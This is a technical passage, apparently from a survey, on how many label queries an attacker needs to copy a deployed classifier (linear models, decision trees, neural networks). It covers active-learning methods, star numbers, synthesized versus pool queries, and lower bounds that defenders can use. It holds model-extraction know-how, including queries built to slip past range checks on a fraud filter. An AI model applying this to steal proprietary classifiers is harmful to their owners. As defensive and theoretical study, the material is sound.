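A linear classifier through the origin labels x by the sign of v·x, where v is a weight vector of length 1. With p features, this class has d = p, one less than with an adjustable offset. Let D be uniform on the unit sphere, so that the disagreement between two classifiers is again the angle between their weight vectors, divided by π. Tilting the victim's boundary just past x gives a candidate that labels x differently, so the flip distance is the angle between x and the boundary, divided by π.

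The inputs with a flip distance of at most r form a band around the boundary, where |v·x| ≤ sin(πr). How much of the sphere the band covers depends on the dimension. The squares of the d coordinates of x add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d, and v·x behaves like one coordinate. In high dimension most inputs therefore lie close to any given boundary, and a thin band holds a lot of them. For small r and large d its probability is about r · √(2πd), which gives

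θ ≈ √(2πd) ≈ 2.5 √d.

Hanneke showed in 2007 that the disagreement coefficient is of order √d. Its exact values are 2 for d = 2, 7.3 for d = 10, 10.8 for d = 20 and 24.9 for d = 100. The Washington notes give the bound as √d, omitting the constant needed to calculate a numerical value. With 100 features, consider all the classifiers that each disagree with the victim on at most 1 percent of inputs. On about 25 percent of inputs, at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the victim.

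Not much of this carries over to real data. Zhu and Nowak (2022) point out in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* that even for linear classifiers, theorists can bound θ only under extra assumptions on D, the usual example being a uniform distribution on the sphere. According to the Washington notes, θ is of order d for linear classifiers with an offset if the density of D has a positive lower bound, but θ is often impossible to calculate outside very symmetrical situations. An offset also brings back the rare-event problem. On the sphere, a victim that accepts only a small cap of probability w has θ of at least 1/w, because a candidate can drop that cap and accept a tiny one around any input instead.

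### Margin-based learning

With θ of order √d, CAL's bound for linear classifiers grows as d^1.5 · log d · log(1/ε). Balcan, Broder and Zhang (2007) found a method, margin-based learning, that avoids the extra √d. Balcan and Long extended the analysis in *Active and Passive Learning of Linear Separators under Log-Concave Distributions* (2012). Log-concave distributions are those whose density has a concave logarithm, such as Gaussians and the uniform distribution on any convex body. The method needs about d · log(1/ε) labels. It works in rounds:

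1. The round starts with a weight vector v whose angle to the victim's is at most α.
2. The attacker queries random inputs from D, but only those close to v's own boundary, where |v·x| is at most about 2α/√d.
3. Among the vectors within angle α of v, the attacker picks one that fits these labels. With enough labels its angle to the victim's is at most α/2, and the next round starts from there.

CAL would query a band of half-width about α, which for d = 100 is five times as wide as the narrow band. For every input in CAL's band, some candidate differs from v, but a single candidate rarely differs from v outside the narrow band. For the uniform sphere in high dimension, about 98 percent of the disagreement between v and a vector at angle α falls inside the narrow band. If r = α/π is the disagreement at the start of the round, the narrow band has a probability of about 5r, whatever the dimension.

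A candidate that still disagrees with the victim on more than r/2 of all inputs must then differ from it on roughly 9 percent of the narrow band. This is close to the 1/(2θ) in CAL's halving argument, which is 10 percent when θ = 5. Setting θ = 5, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 in the general formula gives the following counts.

| Features | Random queries | CAL | Margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23,000 | 7,800 | 2,900 |
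| 100 | 103,000 | 106,000 | 13,300 |

For 100 features, a method other than CAL needs nearly eight times fewer labels than random querying, even though, judging by θ alone, choosing queries would seem to save nothing. The √d comes from CAL's rule of querying every input on which any two candidates differ, not from the problem itself.

Margin-based learning has more requirements than CAL. The attacker has to choose a band width that suits D, and the tails of D must fall off quickly, because heavy tails would put more of the disagreement outside the band.

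### Decision trees

For a long time the theory had no numbers for decision trees. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman Vaughan showed in 2010 that, for inputs distributed uniformly over a cube, θ is finite once one splits the trees into subclasses by number of leaves, but they gave no way to calculate it. The first explicit bounds are those of Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*. Their D is a finite set of n inputs with equal weight, and disagreement is the fraction of these inputs on which two trees differ. The main theorem has two conditions. The inputs must fill a regular grid, with every combination of feature values present, and no path from the root to a leaf may test the same feature twice. Then

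θ = O(ln^depth(n)).

They also prove a lower bound of order ln^(depth − 1)(n), so the power of the logarithm is nearly right, though the lower bound's constant shrinks quickly as the number of features grows.

A small case shows where the logarithms come from. Take two features with 1,000 values each, so n is a million, and a victim that rejects everything. A depth-2 path that tests each feature once, say x₁ ≤ a and then x₂ ≤ b, cuts off a box in a corner of the grid. The flip distance of an input is the share of the grid in the smallest corner box that contains it, which is large for most inputs and small only near the edges. The number of grid points whose coordinates multiply to at most R is about R · ln R. The definition of θ divides by the radius, which cancels the factor R but leaves the logarithm. For this victim, θ is about 25. The general proof splits a tree into single paths, bounds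 the disagreement for each path and each set of features, and adds up the results.

Suppose instead that a path may test x₁ twice. The tests x₁ ≤ a and x₁ > a − 1 isolate the slice x₁ = a, which holds one thousandth of the grid. Every input lies in such a slice, so θ is at least 1,000. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that with repeated features and a depth of at least 2, θ = Ω(n^(1/dim)) for any n distinct inputs, where dim is the number of features. On the grid, a longer path that tests every feature twice can isolate a single input, which raises θ to n.

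The layout of the data can also make θ large, even when no path tests the same feature twice. Suppose all n inputs lie on the diagonal, so that every feature of the i-th input equals i. The path x₁ ≤ i, x₂ ≥ i tests two different features and isolates exactly one input. Every flip distance is then 1/n and θ = Ω(n), the worst possible growth rate. The theorem does allow some unevenness in the weights. If the inputs on the grid have weights between 1 and λ, θ grows by a factor of at most λ², which is 100 when λ = 10.

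Soltani Moakhar and colleagues turn their bound on θ into a query algorithm whose copy disagrees with the victim on at most 1 + ε times as many inputs as the best tree does. If the victim is an allowed tree, the best tree never disagrees with it, so the copy matches it on all n inputs. The label count contains the factor ln^(2·depth + 2)(n), multiplied by terms that grow with the size of the tree. This factor is polylogarithmic, but its power is high. At depth 2, ln⁶(n) alone exceeds n until n passes about 24 million. At depth 5, ln¹²(n) exceeds n until n is about 10²⁰. For smaller n, an attacker could label every input with fewer queries than the bound.

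Probably few deployed trees meet the two conditions. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues don't survey deployed trees, but standard tree-growing programs choose the best split at each node even if the path has already tested that feature. A tree has to test age twice to pick out an age range, and any path longer than the number of features must repeat one. Yes/no features are the main exception, because testing one again on the same path gives no new information. If all combinations of yes/no features are equally likely, two trees of depth k that disagree on some input disagree on at least a fraction 4^(−k) of inputs, so θ is at most 4^k, or 64 for k = 3.

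The grid condition looks harder to meet because features of real customers are correlated. Two features that rise together, such as income and credit limit, come close to the diagonal dataset, because a lower limit on one and an upper limit on the other pick out a narrow group. An attacker who can construct inputs may prefer to measure fidelity on a uniform grid, where the theorem applies, but that guarantee does not carry over to natural inputs.

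### Neural networks

For neural networks, the VC dimension can make the label count very large even before θ is included. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) uses a result by Bartlett and others that a network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W · L · log W. For 10,000 weights in three layers, and a constant of 1, this is about 276,000. The passive baseline at ε = 0.01 is then nearly 28 million labels.

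A small θ would lower the query bound for a CAL-style attacker, but a network with some spare capacity can flip the label of almost any input while changing almost no others. With p features, 2p + 1 extra rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can build a narrow spike around any chosen x. Adding the spike to the victim's score changes the label only at x and in a tiny neighborhood around it. If D is continuous, every flip distance is then practically zero and θ(ε) is about 1/ε. A useful bound has to rule out such spikes by restricting the weights or the inputs.

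Zhu and Nowak give two sufficient conditions. One is that D is supported on countably many points, in which case θ(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε goes to zero, but the result gives no rate. Every distribution over digital images satisfies this condition because there are only finitely many such images, so we can't learn much from the result about θ(ε) at any practical ε.

The other condition is stronger. It requires that the inputs fall into connected clusters, that the clusters of probability below ε add up to only order ε, and that every candidate network keeps its score away from the decision threshold on every cluster. Since the score is continuous, each candidate gives a whole cluster one label. Two candidates within distance r of each other can then differ only on clusters of probability at most r, so θ stays below a constant. The attacker may still not save many queries, because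 copying the victim now means finding one label per cluster, and the condition allows on the order of 1/ε clusters. With that many clusters, d is of order 1/ε, and the product of θ and d is no better than before.

Because θ is hard to bound, Zhu and Nowak also use a coefficient for scores instead of labels. Suppose the class consists of score functions g and includes the true one, g*. By Chebyshev's inequality, a single g whose root-mean-square distance from g* is s can differ from it by more than γ on at most a fraction s²/γ² of inputs. The fraction of inputs on which *some* g within distance s differs from g* by more than γ can be larger. The value-based disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio of this second fraction to s²/γ², over s, over γ above a chosen level, and over all input distributions. For linear scores on p features, it is at most p for every D, whereas the classifier-based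 θ has a known bound only in special cases.

For networks, the bound on this coefficient uses the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each new input has some g that nearly agrees with g* on all the earlier inputs but differs from it by more than γ on the new one. The value-based coefficient is at most four times the eluder dimension. If the score changes by at most Λ per unit of distance and the inputs lie in a ball of radius R, the ball can be covered by small balls that each contain at most 17 members of such a sequence. Counting the small balls gives a bound of order (ΛR/γ)^p, which is 10²⁰ when ΛR/γ = 10 and there are twenty features.

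A better proof can't remove the exponential dependence on p. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) shows that for single-ReLU functions with weights of norm up to R, the eluder dimension at scale ε is at least (R/4ε)^(p/2). Zhu and Nowak prove a similar lower bound on the number of labels, γ^(−Ω(p)), again for a single unit but with randomly drawn labels.

These results are also hard to apply to label-only extraction because they treat the score as the probability of a positive label. If the victim always gives the same input the same label, this probability is 0 or 1 and jumps at the boundary. A score that changes gradually can match the jump only if D puts no inputs near the boundary. Nobody has a bound on θ or related quantities that would give a usable query count for an ordinary network.

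### Estimating the coefficient from samples

Where no formula exists, the attacker can estimate θ without querying the victim. The attacker picks a stand-in victim h from H and draws a sample of unlabeled inputs. For each input x, the attacker searches for a member of H that gives x the opposite label from h and changes as few other labels as possible. The fraction of labels changed estimates the flip distance of x. For each r above ε, the attacker then computes the share of inputs with a flip distance of at most r and divides it by r. The largest of these ratios is the estimate of θ. For a network, the attacker could search by fine-tuning h on the flipped label for x and h's original labels for the rest of the sample.

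The estimate tends to be too low, because an imperfect search misses the closest classifiers that flip an input's label and so overstates the flip distances. The sample also needs several times 1/ε inputs to resolve distances near ε. Since θ depends on the victim, the stand-ins should include some that flag as few inputs as the real victim might.

The table lists the values of θ. Any label counts in it come from the general formula for CAL, with ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and the leading constant set to 1.

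| Attacker's class and victim | Input distribution | θ | Labels for CAL | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | any continuous | 2 | 140 | 4,000 |
| Intervals, victim accepts 25 percent or more | any continuous | 4 | 400 | 5,000 |
| Intervals, victim accepts 1 percent | any continuous | 100 | 16,400 (about 116 in an actual run) | 5,000 |
| The same, with one accepted input known | any continuous | at most 4 | 400 | 5,000 |
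| Linear through the origin, 20 features | uniform on a sphere | 10.8 | 7,800 (margin-based: 2,900) | 23,000 |
| Linear through the origin, 100 features | uniform on a sphere | 24.9 | 106,000 (margin-based: 13,300) | 103,000 |
| Trees, no feature repeated on a path | regular grid of n inputs | O(ln^depth(n)) | a power of ln n, times a factor for tree size | order d/ε |
| Trees, repeated features allowed | any n distinct inputs | Ω(n^(1/dim)) | bound grows as a power of n | order d/ε |
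| Trees, no feature repeated on a path | n inputs on a diagonal | Ω(n) | no saving | order d/ε |
| Neural networks with spare units | continuous | about 1/ε | no saving | order d/ε |
| Neural networks, one label per cluster | separated clusters | bounded by a constant | order d · log(1/ε), with d up to the number of clusters | order d/ε |

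## When choosing queries saves nothing, and what synthesized inputs restore

A large θ rules out a saving for CAL, but another method can still save queries, as margin-based learning does on the sphere. Proving that no attacker can copy a class of victims with few queries requires a lower bound that covers every possible method. The size of that bound depends mostly on which inputs the attacker can send.

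### One bit per label

A label from a two-class victim is one of two answers, so an attacker who sends q queries can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers. If the attacker makes no random choices, each sequence leads to one copy, so there are at most 2^q possible copies. Now suppose H contains M victims, any two of which disagree on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs. No copy can be within ε of two of them, so an attack that works on all M needs 2^q ≥ M, or

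q ≥ log₂ M.

Randomizing the attack hardly changes this lower bound. An attacker who may fail with probability δ needs at most log₂(1/(1 − δ)) fewer labels, or 0.07 of a label at δ = 0.05. The argument doesn't restrict the inputs, so the bound applies to synthesized queries as well as pool queries.

For the fraud filter with a uniform D, 50 cutoffs fit between 0 and 1 with gaps of more than 0.02. At ε = 0.01, the attacker therefore needs at least log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 labels, which rounds up to six. Binary search needs only six if the attacker puts the copy's cutoff in the middle of the last interval.

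For linear classifiers through the origin and a uniform D on the sphere, M is the number of unit vectors that fit with every pairwise angle above 2πε. If no further vector fits, the caps of angular radius 2πε around the chosen ones cover the sphere. Each cap holds at most a fraction ½ · sin^(d−1)(2πε) of it, so M is at least 2/sin^(d−1)(2πε), and

q ≥ 1 + (d − 1) · log₂(1/(2πε)).

The lower bound on the number of labels grows as d · log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the allowed error. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) derives the same growth from an information bound of Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1993). At ε = 0.001, the lower bound is about 140 labels for 20 features and 725 for 100. The estimates for margin-based learning are 2,900 and 13,300, about twenty times as high.

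### An example that defeats every pool attack

With pool queries alone, an attacker can need far more queries than that lower bound. Let D put equal probability on N points of the parabola y = x², with x-coordinates 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1), …, N/(N + 1). The tangent at any of these points touches the parabola nowhere else, so raising it slightly puts that point below the line and leaves the others above it. So for each point i there is a linear classifier hᵢ that rejects point i and accepts the rest. There is also a classifier h₀ that accepts every point.

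Set ε = 1/(4N). Then h₀ and hᵢ disagree on a fraction 1/N = 4ε of inputs, and no copy is within ε of both. Suppose a pool attack succeeds with probability at least 3/4 against each of these victims, using at most q labels. Sharma's proof that q must be large goes as follows:

1. Run the attack against h₀, and let pᵢ be the probability that it queries point i. Since the attack sends at most q queries, the pᵢ add up to at most q.
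2. Run it against hᵢ with the same unlabeled inputs and the same random choices. Unless the attack queries point i, every answer is the same as before, and so is the copy.
3. A copy that is good for h₀ is bad for hᵢ. The attack therefore fails against hᵢ with probability at least 3/4 − pᵢ.
4. That failure probability may be at most 1/4, so pᵢ ≥ 1/2 for every i. Adding up over all N points gives q ≥ N/2 = 1/(8ε).

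At ε = 0.001 there are 250 points, and the attacker needs at least 125 labels. Querying every point once takes 250 labels, and an attacker who draws points at random needs 346 to hit a given point with probability 3/4. Choosing the queries therefore saves less than a factor of three over random draws. The one-bit floor for these 251 victims is much lower, at eight labels.

More unlabeled inputs don't help, and neither does knowing D exactly. Sharma also gets the same bound after replacing each point with a small smooth bump, so the bound doesn't depend on D being discrete. The example goes back to Dasgupta (2004), who used points on a circle. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the points can all lie on a short arc. An attacker who already knows almost exactly which way the boundary faces may therefore still have to query every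 point.

However, a copy that accepts everything needs no labels and has a fidelity of at least 99.6 percent against all 251 victims. The 125 labels are needed only to raise that fidelity to 99.9 percent.

### The star number

Hanneke and Yang used this pattern to define the star number of a class. A star set consists of inputs x₁, …, x_s for which H contains classifiers h₀, h₁, …, h_s such that, for each i from 1 to s, hᵢ differs from h₀ on xᵢ and on no other input in the set. The star number of H, written s, is the size of its largest star set, or infinity if there are star sets of every size.

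For thresholds, s = 2, because two of any three scores lie on the same side of h₀'s cutoff, and a cutoff that flips the label of the farther one also flips the label of the nearer one. For intervals, s is infinite, because a tiny interval can contain any one score and exclude the others. The parabola example shows that s is also infinite for linear classifiers with an offset and at least two features. Every set that H shatters is also a star set, so s is at least d, but no function of d gives an upper bound on s.

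Hanneke and Yang's theorem concerns the best possible pool attack in the realizable case, under the worst D and the worst victim in H. For ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3, the number of labels it needs is at least of order

max( min(s, 1/ε), d, log min(1/ε, |H|) )

and at most of order

min( s, d/ε, s·d/log s ) · log(1/ε).

If s is finite, the label count grows as log(1/ε) for every input distribution. If s is infinite, some distribution requires at least order 1/ε labels.

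A halving algorithm by Hegedűs (1995), which Wang and Dughmi describe, shows why a finite star number s is enough. The attacker draws a pool of m inputs, lists the ways the surviving members of H can label it, and notes the label that most of these labelings give each input. Hanneke and Yang proved that the pool always contains a set of at most s inputs whose majority labels together fit at most one of the labelings. The attacker queries those inputs. If every answer matches the majority, at most one labeling remains and the search is over; otherwise, at least half of the labelings are eliminated. Each halving therefore takes at most s labels, and there are at most about (em/d)^d labelings initially, so s · d · log₂(em/d) labels are enough.

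Even a finite star number s can be too large for choosing queries to help. For intervals of length at least 0.01, s is about 200. At ε = 0.01, the lower bound is of order 1/ε = 100, the same growth as for random querying. Choosing queries starts to save labels only when 1/ε is well above 200. The star number also limits the disagreement coefficient θ(ε), whose largest value over all distributions and victims is exactly min(s, 1/ε).

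Most classes that an attacker would use have an infinite star number, since a class has all the star sets of any class it contains. Trees that can test one feature twice contain the intervals, and neural networks contain the linear classifiers. For linear classifiers and for boxes (rules that accept an input when each feature lies in its own range), Hanneke and Yang show that learning under the worst distribution requires on the order of d/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors. Under that distribution, choosing queries from a pool saves almost no labels compared with drawing them at random.

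But the theorem only guarantees that a bad distribution exists. Margin-based learning shows that the uniform distribution on the sphere is not a bad one for linear classifiers through the origin.

### Victims with known directions

An attacker who knows something about the victim can sometimes shrink H until its star number is finite. Black, Larsen and colleagues study linear classifiers whose weight vector is one of K known vectors and whose cutoff is unknown. Each vector orders the n inputs of a pool, and in the order given by the victim's vector, the labels switch only once. A binary search in each of the K orders takes about K · log₂ n labels in total, and finding out which result is correct takes up to K more.

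Their algorithm searches all the orders together. A constant number of queries either rules out one vector or shrinks the set of unresolved inputs by a constant factor, so the total is O(K + log n). They also prove that no pool attack can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a target fidelity of 1 − ε, log(1/ε) replaces log n.

The simplest example is a decision stump, which compares a single feature with a cutoff. With 20 features and a pool of 100,000 inputs, a separate binary search on each feature takes about 340 labels in total, compared with 37 for K + log₂ n. The gain also applies to simple scorecards. If the victim adds or subtracts at most two of 20 features with equal weight, K is 800.

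For decision trees, choosing queries is guaranteed to save labels only at depth one. Using the diagonal layout from the previous section, Black, Larsen and colleagues show that copying a two-class tree of depth 2 can take order n labels, no matter which pool attack is used.

This hardness comes from leaves that share labels. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) consider trees in which every leaf has its own label. Each class is then a single box, so if two inputs have the same label, every input in the box they span has that label too. With k leaves and p features, 2^(O(k)) · (p + log n) labels are enough to determine the rest in any pool of n inputs. A victim that sorts customers into six risk grades, one per leaf, can therefore be much easier to copy than one with the same tree that answers only "accept" or "reject".

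### Querying off the curve

Pool attacks fail on the parabola because D has no inputs where the candidate lines are easy to tell apart. The lines have different slopes, so they spread out as they leave the curve. The line that cuts off a point with x-coordinate t crosses the right edge of the unit square, x = 1, at a height of about 1 − (1 − t)², which increases with t.

An attacker who can synthesize inputs first queries the corner (1, 0). Every hᵢ rejects it and h₀ accepts it. If the victim rejects it, the attacker runs a binary search up the right edge to find the height of the line, which takes another ⌈log₂ N⌉ labels. With N = 250, the attacker identifies the victim exactly after at most nine labels, compared with at least 125 for any pool attack. Both features stay between 0 and 1 in every query, so a server that only checks the range of each feature would not block them.

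Wang and Dughmi prove that the exponential saving holds for two-feature linear classifiers under every distribution. Their attacker draws a pool and works out all its labels with synthesized queries, relying on the fact that any input lying between inputs with the same label also has that label. In each round, the attacker finds a central point such that every half-plane containing it holds at least a third of the unresolved inputs. The attacker then puts a rectangle around these inputs, with axes through the central point, and queries the four corners. If three corners have the same label, so do the many inputs in the triangle between them. Otherwise, the attacker also queries the central point and the midpoints of two edges.

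Each round uses at most seven queries to determine the labels of at least a twelfth of the remaining inputs. A pool of 20,000 inputs therefore takes at most 114 rounds, or about 800 labels.

The proof uses the geometry of the plane. For d features, Hopkins, Kane, Lovett and Mahajan (2020) found a different algorithm that labels any n points with order d · log² d · log n synthesized queries. Black, Larsen and colleagues showed that this task requires at least order d · log n queries, so a better algorithm could reduce the number by at most a factor of log² d. Synthesized queries therefore restore the exponential saving for linear victims, whatever the input distribution.

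### Why intervals stay hard

Synthesized inputs help with lines because a line that cuts off one point continues beyond the data, where the attacker can look for it. An interval has no such continuation. Suppose the range of a score is divided into N separate intervals of equal probability, and the victim accepts one of them or none. Any input, sampled or synthesized, falls in only one interval, so its label tests only one candidate. The four steps of the parabola argument apply unchanged, and the attacker needs at least 1/(8ε) labels.

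Wang and Dughmi use intervals to show that synthesized queries do not always help. Any continuous distribution D can be divided into N intervals, so the attacker can't count on a favorable one. Boxes, trees that test a feature twice, and networks with spare units have the same problem.

Nobody has found a counterpart of the star number for synthesized queries. Wang and Dughmi first tried the number of labels needed to confirm a correct guess of the victim's identity. That number can be misleading. They construct a class in which each classifier's boundary is a flat line with one triangular bump. Each victim's line has a different height, chosen from k · 2^k closely spaced heights, and the bump cycles through k positions as the height increases.

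An attacker who suspects a particular height can confirm it, and therefore the place of the bump, with two labels, one just above the line and one just below. But an attacker without a guess must either test the k places one by one or run a binary search over the heights, and both take about k steps. Mixing the two methods doesn't help. Since missing the bump can produce an error of 1/k, this attacker needs on the order of 1/ε labels.

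They show that synthesized queries give exponential savings if a constant number of them is enough to halve the possible labelings of any pool at any stage of the search. They now conjecture that this condition is also necessary.

### When a pool is as good as synthesized queries

For linear victims, the remaining question is which distributions supply the useful inputs by themselves. Sharma answers it for classifiers through the origin, whose labels depend only on the direction of an input and not on its length. The answer has two conditions:

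- No hyperplane: every hyperplane through the origin has probability zero under D.
- Coverage: for every open set of directions, D gives positive probability to that set together with its mirror image.

If both hold and the attacker has an unlimited pool, then order

d · log³ d · log(d/(εδ))

labels are enough for every such D and every victim. The result needs no assumption about density, symmetry or tails. It also covers linear classifiers with an offset if D reaches every part of the feature space and gives no hyperplane positive probability, as any Gaussian distribution with full rank does.

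The proof uses pool inputs in place of synthesized ones. When the algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues calls for a certain input, the attacker waits for a pool input in nearly the same direction. An input in nearly the opposite direction also works, with its label reversed. The difficulty is that a nearby input can lie on the other side of the victim's boundary, and then its label is wrong however often the attacker asks. Sharma deals with this in four steps:

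1. From unlabeled inputs alone, the attacker computes a margin so small that hardly any inputs lie that close to any hyperplane through the origin. The no-hyperplane condition guarantees that such a margin exists.
2. The attacker draws a sample of order d/ε inputs, up to logarithms, whose labels would determine a good copy. With high probability all of them are at least this margin away from the victim's boundary.
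3. The attacker runs the algorithm of Hopkins and colleagues to find the labels of this sample, and answers each synthesized query with a pool input. Coverage guarantees that a suitable input eventually turns up.
4. Sharma's version of the algorithm tolerates wrong answers to queries very close to the boundary. This costs one extra factor of log d.

The two conditions can also apply to different distributions, with fidelity defined on a D that satisfies the no-hyperplane condition and queries drawn from another source that satisfies coverage. An attacker with a few inputs from D could draw the queries from a large, varied public collection.

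With the constant set to 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 6,900 labels for 20 features and 142,000 for 100. The passive baselines are 23,000 and 103,000. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a saving at 100 features and this fidelity. It is mainly useful for showing how the label count grows as ε shrinks.

### What goes wrong when a condition fails

The parabola example applies again when D lacks coverage. Adding a third coordinate equal to 1 to every point turns the lines in the plane into planes through the origin. D can be smooth and symmetric and satisfy the no-hyperplane condition, yet have no inputs near the directions that distinguish the candidates. A pool attacker then needs at least 1/(8ε) labels, while an attacker who can synthesize inputs needs on the order of log(1/ε).

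Without the no-hyperplane condition, tiny tilts of the victim's boundary can be hard for a pool attacker to detect. Sharma takes four features and puts half of the probability on N points that all lie on one hyperplane, with the other half spread out as a Gaussian. The base victim's boundary is that hyperplane. A very slight tilt of the boundary can flip any chosen one of the N points without changing the others. None of the Gaussian inputs lies exactly on the hyperplane, so a small enough tilt leaves the labels of all the queried ones unchanged. A pool attacker again has to try the N points one at a time, and needs at least N/2 labels in expectation at ε = 1/(16N). An attacker who can place queries exactly on the hyperplane needs about log₂ N.

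Real data often violate the no-hyperplane condition. If a feature is zero for many customers, those customers all lie on one hyperplane through the origin. The guarantee then no longer applies, but the victim may still be easy to copy. Sharma points out that many distributions that fail a condition remain easy.

### The price in unlabeled inputs

Even when both conditions hold, the attacker may have to wait a very long time for a suitable input. Sharma proves that, with three or more features, no pool size fixed in advance is enough for all such distributions. For any pool size, some smooth distribution with positive density everywhere requires at least 1/(10ε) labels for ε up to 1/32.

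The construction adds a Gaussian background to the parabola. If an attacker plans to examine a million inputs, each input is given a one in a hundred million chance of coming from the background. There is then a 99 percent chance that all million inputs fall on the parabola and the attacker sees none of the informative directions.

The wait is also long for well-behaved distributions. On the uniform sphere with 20 features, the probability that a pool input lies within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of a given direction or its opposite is below 10⁻¹⁹, and the simulation requires much closer matches. The long wait on the sphere is due to Sharma's method, since margin-based learning needs only about d/ε unlabeled inputs there, up to logarithmic factors.

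In other cases every method needs many labels. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2024) studied Gaussian inputs and linear victims whose offset leaves only a small fraction b of inputs with one of the two labels. With a pool of m inputs, every attack needs at least about d/(b · log m) labels to bring the disagreement below b/2. Squaring the size of the pool only halves this bound. To reduce the number of labels to polylogarithmic in 1/b, the attacker would need a pool whose size is exponential in d/b.

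Heavy tails have a similar effect if the attacker fixes the pool size in advance. Sharma sorts distributions on p features by a tail exponent a. A density f has exponent a if f^(−1/a) is convex, and a smaller a allows heavier tails. For p at least 3, the table gives the largest θ(ε) among victims whose boundary passes through the mean. When θ grows as a power of 1/ε, it also gives the number of labels a pool attacker needs, up to logarithmic factors.

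| Tail exponent | Any distribution with that exponent | Distributions symmetric about the mean |
|---|---|---|
| a > p + 1 | at most order log(1/ε) | at most order log(1/ε) |
| p < a ≤ p + 1 | order (1/ε)^((p−2)/p) | at most order log(1/ε) |
| a ≤ p | order 1/ε | order 1/ε |

With 20 features, the middle exponent is 0.9. At ε = 0.001 this gives about 500 queries, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for 1/ε. The jump at p + 1 occurs because a very rare but very distant tail can pull the mean to the edge of the bulk of the data. A boundary through the mean can then cut off a small cap of the bulk, just as a boundary with an offset can. Symmetry prevents this by keeping the mean in the middle. At a = p, even symmetric distributions can spread their directions so unevenly that each informative region tests only one candidate.

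Few real distributions are likely to fall in the lower rows. A density that falls off as a power of the distance, (1 + |x|)^(−a), has finite variance only if a > p + 2, which puts it in the top row. Sharma's hard examples all have tails that are very heavy up to some distance and lighter beyond it. They also change with ε and the pool size, so they don't limit how fast the error falls for one fixed victim and distribution.

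### Which lower bounds a defender can use

The one-bit floor holds against every attacker who sees only labels, but it is too low to offer much protection. A customer's quota of 1,000 queries exceeds the floor for a linear victim with 100 features at 99.9 percent fidelity. The floor also assumes that the attacker considers every member of H possible. Someone who knows the training data or the vendor's default settings has fewer victims to tell apart, so the floor drops to the logarithm of that smaller number.

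Lower bounds for pool queries are higher, but they do not apply to an attacker who can send any input. Ordinary active learning had a good reason to leave out synthesized inputs: people supplied the labels, and Baum and Lang reported in 1992 that the method can work poorly when a person has to judge artificial inputs. A deployed classifier labels whatever it receives. A defender can therefore use a pool bound only if the interface makes inputs hard to fabricate, as when every query to a payment filter must be a real transaction on a real account. Victim classifiers such as intervals and boxes don't need this protection for their lower bound to hold, since it covers synthesized queries too.

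The defender also has to work with the actual D, while a theorem about the star number lets the worst D do the damage. One of Sharma's lemmas makes it possible to check a given case. Suppose the defender finds M separate groups of inputs, and for each group a member of H that differs from some base classifier on that group and nowhere else. If any two of these members disagree on more than 2ε of inputs, every pool attack that succeeds against all of them with probability 1 − δ needs at least

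M(1 − δ) − 1

labels. With 400 groups that each have a probability of 0.0025, this comes to 379 labels at ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.05. Sharma states the lemma for linear classifiers, but the proof uses nothing specific to them.

Even then, the bound applies to the set of candidates as a whole. The proof picks the victim at random from the M candidates, so an attack can be slow on average over them and still be fast on the deployed classifier. For example, intervals have a worst-case bound of 125 labels at ε = 0.001, but an attacker needs only about twenty to copy an interval that accepts 30 percent of inputs. A defender who wants a figure for a particular victim has to run the best known attacks against it, and the result shows only how many labels those attacks need.

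## When the attacker's class cannot match the victim

Suppose a victim accepts scores above 0.5, except those between 0.70 and 0.75, which it rejects under a special rule. D is uniform between 0 and 1. The attacker doesn't know about the exception and fits threshold classifiers, which accept everything above a cutoff. The best of these has its cutoff at 0.5 and disagrees with the victim only between 0.70 and 0.75, so the mismatch floor ν is 0.05.

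The attacker runs a binary search over a pool. The victim rejects the input at 0.49 and then the one at 0.72. A threshold that rejects 0.72 also rejects everything below it, so the attacker never queries that range again, and the search ends at 0.75. The copy now rejects all the scores between 0.50 and 0.70, which the victim accepts, so the two disagree on 20 percent of inputs, four times the floor. More labels won't reduce the disagreement, because every later query lies above 0.72, where the victim behaves exactly like a threshold at 0.75.

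CAL reaches the same threshold in one run out of five, when the first input to land between 0.50 and 0.75 falls in the exception, which makes up a fifth of that range. An attacker who labels random inputs and picks the threshold with the fewest errors avoids the problem, because the accepted inputs between 0.50 and 0.70 outnumber the rejected ones in the exception.

### Deleting candidates only on statistical evidence

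In the realizable case, one wrong label proves that a candidate is not the victim, whichever input the attacker chose. When H doesn't contain the victim, every candidate gets some labels wrong, and one that does badly on the queried inputs may still be the best on D as a whole. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, gave the first active method that copes with any kind of mismatch. They called it A², for "agnostic active". Each round goes like this:

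1. The attacker draws random inputs from D, keeps those in the region of disagreement, and queries them.
2. From these labels the attacker computes a lower and an upper bound on how often each surviving candidate disagrees with the victim in the region.
3. The attacker deletes a candidate only if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
4. Once the region has shrunk to half its probability, a new round starts with fresh labels.

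The method stops when the uncertainty about the best candidate's disagreement, multiplied by the probability of the region, is at most ε. It can safely skip inputs outside the region because all the remaining candidates give the same labels there and so make the same mistakes. The best candidate inside the region is therefore also the best overall.

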